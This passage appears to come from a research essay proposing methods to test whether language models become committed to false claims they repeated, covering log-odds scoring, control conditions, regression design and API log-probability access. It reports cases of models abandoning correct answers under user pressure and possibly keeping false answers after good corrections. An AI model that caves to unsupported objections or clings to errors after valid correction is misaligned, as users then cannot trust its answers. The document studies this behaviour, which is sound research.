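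Researchers should track confidence in the original claim throughout, even if the model changes its answer. Guessing games run by Zhang, Yang and colleagues show how much the result can depend on which answer is tracked. They measured Llama 3.1 70B's confidence in a city by how often the model named it in repeated guesses. Confidence in the model's current guess had almost no trend over the turns (a Kendall's tau of 0.03), while confidence in the correct city mostly rose (0.63).

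Researchers can score any fixed answer, even one the model would not have written, by supplying its tokens and reading the probability the model assigns to each. Tran computed sequence likelihood this way. The scored answer should always follow the same opening words, such as "The name is", because a token's probability also depends on its position in the reply, as it did in the essay-scoring debates.

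Let $c$ be the false claim and $r$ the right answer. The log-odds of the claim against the right answer at turn $t$ are

$$L_t = \log \frac{p_t(c)}{p_t(r)},$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in $x$. When $L_t$ is zero, the two answers are equally probable, and when it is positive, the claim is ahead. The rise before the correction is $\Delta = L_3 - L_1$. If the right answer has several accepted names, researchers can add up their probabilities.

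The claim's own probability is a poorer measure because it can rise without the claim becoming more probable relative to the right answer. Suppose that the false name, "Dr Telmarick", has a probability of 0.20 at turn 1 and the right name, "Dr Brandt", has 0.05, with most of the rest going to other formats, such as a first name or "Professor". By turn 3 the format is clear from the conversation, and the two names have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15. The false name's probability has tripled, but it is still four times as probable as the right one, so the log-odds are 1.39 at both turns.

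Equal evidence also changes log-odds by an equal amount, whatever the starting confidence. By Bayes' rule, advice from someone who is right 80% of the time changes the log-odds between two options by 1.39. The same advice raises an option's probability from 50% to 80%, but from 95% only to 98.7%.

### What each control removes

Repetition should make true claims more probable too, so the model should also repeat true claims, as often as it repeats the false ones. Subtracting the rise for true claims from the rise for false claims removes the general effect of repetition. The comparison works only if the claims are of the same kind, such as surnames or dates, and start at similar probabilities. No probability can exceed 1, so a true claim that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05 in log-probability, while a false claim that starts at 0.10 can gain up to 2.3. Without matching, the false claims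 would seem to rise more even if repetition affected true and false claims in the same way.

Kumaran and colleagues reported a ceiling effect of this kind. Supportive advice added 0.17 to Gemma 3 12B's confidence when they hid the model's first answer. When they showed the answer, the advice added only 0.01 beyond the boost from seeing it. They attribute the difference to confidence scores that were already mostly above 0.9. Log-odds have no upper limit, but matching claims on starting probability still matters, because Xu and colleagues found that repetition raises a sentence's probability faster when the sentence is more probable to begin with.

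Matching can also introduce an error. Models usually give true answers higher probabilities than false ones, so the true claims that match will have unusually low starting scores. Some will have scored low only because of how the question was worded, and their scores will rise once the conversation uses other words. Averaging the starting score over several wordings of the question would reduce this problem.

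Placebo turns control for the effect of a longer conversation. The user exchanges a few neutral messages with the model instead of having it repeat the claim. In the guessing games, such messages raised some confidence signals and lowered others, so researchers need to measure their effect for each model and signal they use. Researchers should also avoid wording that could seem like approval.

Hiding the model's earlier answers, as in the latitude experiment, shows how much of the rise in confidence depends on the model seeing them. Researchers can also separate copying from authorship by leaving the words in place and attributing them to someone else. The difference in confidence between the two versions is an estimate of the effect of authorship, provided that nothing else changes, including what the prompt says about the author's reliability.

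A fresh chat is a useful baseline for persistence because it removes the whole conversation. The model answers the question once, and the user immediately sends the correction that would otherwise come at turn 4.

Researchers can use paraphrases to test whether the rise in confidence depends on exact words. For example, if the earlier turns say that a moss came from "the Netherlands", researchers can score "Holland". If the score for "Holland" also rises, the model isn't just copying tokens, though it could still be copying the meaning. One of Tran's results suggests that a change can carry over from one wording to another. When the user gave the right answer under a different accepted name, Qwen2.5-7B fixed 77% of 69 persistent errors, but only about half of the fixed answers repeated that exact name. A made-up surname like "Telmarick" has no natural paraphrase, so this test needs other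 kinds of claim.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that researchers run every version and find these average rises between turns 1 and 3. All the numbers are invented:

| Version | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|
| False claims, repeated twice | 1.5 |
| Matched true claims, repeated twice | 1.4 |
| False claims, placebo turns instead of repeats | 0.2 |
| False claims, earlier answers hidden | 0.1 |
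| False claims, repeated but attributed to someone else | 1.2 |
| False claims, repeated, then scored in new words | 0.6 |

For simplicity, we assume that the probabilities of the competing answers don't change, so the rises in log-probability are also rises in log-odds.

A rise of 1.5 in the natural log of a probability multiplies the probability by about 4.5, so a false claim that started at 0.10 would reach 0.45. A matched true claim, with a rise of 1.4, would go from 0.10 to about 0.41. Only the difference of 0.1 between the two rises could be specific to false claims. A researcher who tested only false claims would have reported the full rise of 1.5 and might have mistaken it for growing commitment to them.

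The other rows help explain the 1.5. Almost none of it remains when the model can't see its earlier answers, but most of it remains when the text attributes those answers to someone else. Attributing them to the model instead adds 0.3. These differences overlap, so they don't have to add up to 1.5.

A remainder of 0.1 would also be hard to detect. If the rise in confidence had a standard deviation of 0.8 across claims, researchers would need about 1,000 claims of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it.

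### From the rise to persistence

False claims might gain slightly more confidence than true ones simply because they contain rarer names, so even a reliable remainder of 0.1 wouldn't be evidence of commitment. A model could also be equally committed to its true claims. Subtracting their rise would then subtract the effect of commitment too, so a remainder of zero wouldn't rule commitment out.

The decisive step is to find out whether the false claims that rose more before the correction are also harder to correct. Researchers can use a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements at once:

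$$\log \frac{P(\text{kept})}{P(\text{dropped})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L_1 + \beta_2 \Delta + \beta_3 n + \beta_4 m.$$

Here $L_1$ is the claim's log-odds at turn 1, $\Delta$ is the rise, $n$ is the number of times the claim appeared before the correction, and $m$ is the claim's length in tokens. The regression must include $L_1$ because a claim that starts with high log-odds may survive for that reason alone. It must also include $m$ because $\Delta$ sums the changes over the claim's tokens, which gives long claims more room to rise. Researchers should assign $n$ at random. Otherwise, the claims repeated most often might be the ones that would have survived anyway.

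Kumaran and colleagues fitted a similar formula to Gemma 3 12B's changes of mind on SimpleQA, using initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible as predictors. The formula had no term for an earlier rise in confidence because the advice came in the second prompt, after only one answer.

The most important number in the proposed regression is $\beta_2$. If it were 0.5, a claim that had risen by 1.5 would have about 2.1 times the odds of surviving as an otherwise identical claim that hadn't risen. If the second claim survived 20% of the time, the first would survive about 35% of the time.

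A $\beta_2$ close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would favour the context explanation because the words had become easier to predict but the claim was no harder to correct. With a wide margin of error, the result would be inconclusive. A negative $\beta_2$ would also favour context, because the claims most affected by the earlier text would also be the most affected by the correction. If $n$ predicts persistence and $\Delta$ does not, repetition would make claims harder to correct, but a rise in confidence would not indicate which ones.

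A positive $\beta_2$ would be evidence of commitment, but not conclusive evidence, because some claims are easier to copy than others. Confidence in such a claim might rise more when the model repeats it, and the claim might also survive a correction more often because its copies outweigh a single mention of the right answer. To check this, researchers can add a fifth predictor, the rise in confidence for the same claim in the version that attributes it to someone else. If $\beta_2$ then drops to about zero, ease of copying explains the link between rising confidence and survival. If $\beta_2$ stays positive, the extra rise that comes from the claim being the model's own answer predicts which claims survive, which would be the strongest evidence for commitment that this design could produce.

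The link should also hold when the user gives good grounds for the correction. A model that keeps its answer after an unsupported objection may be behaving sensibly, so this is weak evidence of commitment. Researchers could also fit the regression to true claims that a user wrongly disputes. If $\beta_2$ were about the same, the model would generally tend to keep answers whose probability had risen, rather than be especially committed to false ones.

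A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each predictor, so five predictors would require 50 surviving false claims. In Tran's experiment, about 22% of Qwen2.5-7B's persistent errors survived a plainly stated right answer. At that rate, the test would need about 225 false claims for each kind of correction, and probably many more to detect a modest effect.

### Access to token probabilities

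The test is hardest to run on the strongest commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, doesn't return log-probabilities. It also doesn't accept a custom temperature, so researchers can't make it always pick the most probable token. They would have to repeat each correction several times and record how often the model kept the claim.

Some of OpenAI's other models may still be usable. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, except when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." OpenAI's *model guidance* says GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot. GPT-6 Sol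 and GPT-6 Luna are therefore more promising, but a researcher should send a test request before planning a study around them.

For Google's models, access to log-probabilities may depend on the interface. Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, got an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that this interface didn't support them yet. The exchange concerns an old model and doesn't cover Google's own request format, so it's a poor guide to current Gemini models. For both Gemini and Claude, the provider's current documentation is a better source.

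Even a service that returns probabilities for the model's own words may not be enough, because the log-odds also require the probability of an answer the model didn't write. Open-weight models avoid this problem. They also let researchers edit earlier turns freely, which several of the controls require.

Researchers should still check their scoring procedure first by rescoring an answer in its original context, which should reproduce the original numbers. Tran's check of the probe failed at this step. The recomputed activations had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the stored ones, below the 0.95 Tran had required (1 is a perfect match). Reusing the exact tokens the model had generated didn't solve the problem.

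### Reasoning before the answer

Hidden reasoning can mask a model's doubt even when the probabilities are available. Suppose a model reasons privately, concludes "so it was Telmarick", and then writes its reply. The name will have a probability close to 1 in the reply, because the model can copy it from its reasoning. Any doubt would show up earlier, in how likely the reasoning was to reach Telmarick rather than Brandt.

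With an open-weight model, researchers can generate the reasoning many times, score both names after each version, and average each name's probability before computing the log-odds. With a model that returns only text, they can count how often each name appears in repeated replies. But 20 replies are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.95 from 0.999, a difference of almost 4 in log-odds, so this method would miss many of the rises the test is meant to measure. Turning the reasoning off is simpler where possible, but the results may not apply to the model with reasoning on.

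### Corrections with and without an answer

Naming a wrong answer in an objection can make some models give in more often and others less often. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine reasoning models on four-option questions that the models had first answered correctly. Grok-4.1 gave in 44 times when the user suggested a particular wrong answer, but only 8 times in total after "Are you sure?" and "I don't agree with you. Think again." GPT-5.1 gave in 3 times after the suggestion and 18 times in total after the other two messages.

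A study that mixes corrections that give the right answer with corrections that don't could mistake an effect of the correction for a difference between claims. The simplest solution is to assign each claim at random to one kind of correction and analyse the two groups separately. Persistence is stronger evidence of commitment when the correction gives the right answer, because the model then has an alternative available.

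### Showing a model its own confidence

*Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduced confidence-aware response generation, which is intended to make models more stable. After each reply, the method computes a confidence score from the token probabilities and writes it into the conversation, so the model's next reply depends on both its earlier answers and their scores. MTCal, by contrast, corrects the score without showing it to the model.

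They tested the method on 700 four-option questions. After a right answer, the user sent eight different challenges in a row, such as "Most people disagree with this. Are you sure you're correct?" Average accuracy over the eight rounds was 74.8% with the scores, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o without them. Accuracy also varied less from round to round, ranging from 74.0% to 75.7% with the scores and from 69.6% to 74.7% without them.

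These figures appear to count the questions that GPT-4o got wrong at the start as errors in every round. If its initial accuracy of 78% was the same in both conditions, about 96% of its replies to the challenges were correct with the scores and about 91% without them.

This is a useful gain, but the study challenged only right answers, so a method that made the model ignore all objections would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether a model that sees its own scores would also keep more false answers after a good correction.

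The score itself has a weakness too. It is the sequence likelihood of the phrase "The correct answer: X", where only X varies. If the model is certain of the four fixed tokens and gives X a probability of 0.25, which is a blind guess among four options, the score is

$$(1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.25)^{1/5} \approx 0.76.$$

The score compresses differences in probability, so a probability of 0.5 for X gives a score of 0.87. This helps explain why GPT-4o's average score was between 97% and 99% in seven of the eight rounds. Scores this close together give the model little information about which answers to defend. Researchers running the test proposed here should score only the tokens of the claim.

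In 2026, Li, Krishnan and Padman tried the method on reasoning models and found no benefit. They also added the control that the original study lacked, random scores between 50% and 100%. These are their results for GPT-5.1:

| Scores in the conversation | Average accuracy after challenges |
|---|---|
| None | 98.50% |
| From the answer phrase | 98.29% |
| From the whole reply | 98.39% |
| Random | 98.88% |

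The random scores did best, but the gaps were tiny and GPT-5.1 had almost no room to improve. On a second measure, which gives more weight to early rounds, all three kinds of score did slightly better than none. These results are too weak to show that random scores helped, and they give no evidence that the real values did.

Li, Krishnan and Padman blame overconfidence, which they attribute to the model's own reasoning. The scores averaged 93.5% and ranged from 75% to 100%. The bottom of that range is close to the 76% the formula gives a blind guess, and the average corresponds to a probability of only about 71% for the answer itself. Much of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from the four fixed tokens. Also, if the restriction described on OpenAI's forum applied to their tests, GPT-5.1 could have returned these probabilities only with its reasoning turned off.

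Compressing the scores shouldn't change their order much, so the formula can't fully explain why they separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57. The scores also poorly predicted which right answers the model would give up. The model changed 9.3% of its answers in the least confident third and 6.2% in the most confident third. With 193 questions in each group, that is a difference of about six answers, which could easily be chance.

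Adding random confidence scores to the proposed test could still be useful. Researchers could randomly place a high or low score beside each false claim, then send the same well-supported correction to every conversation. If the chatbot kept the claims with high scores more often, the displayed confidence would have made them harder to correct. That would be an effect of context, because random scores carry no information about the claims.
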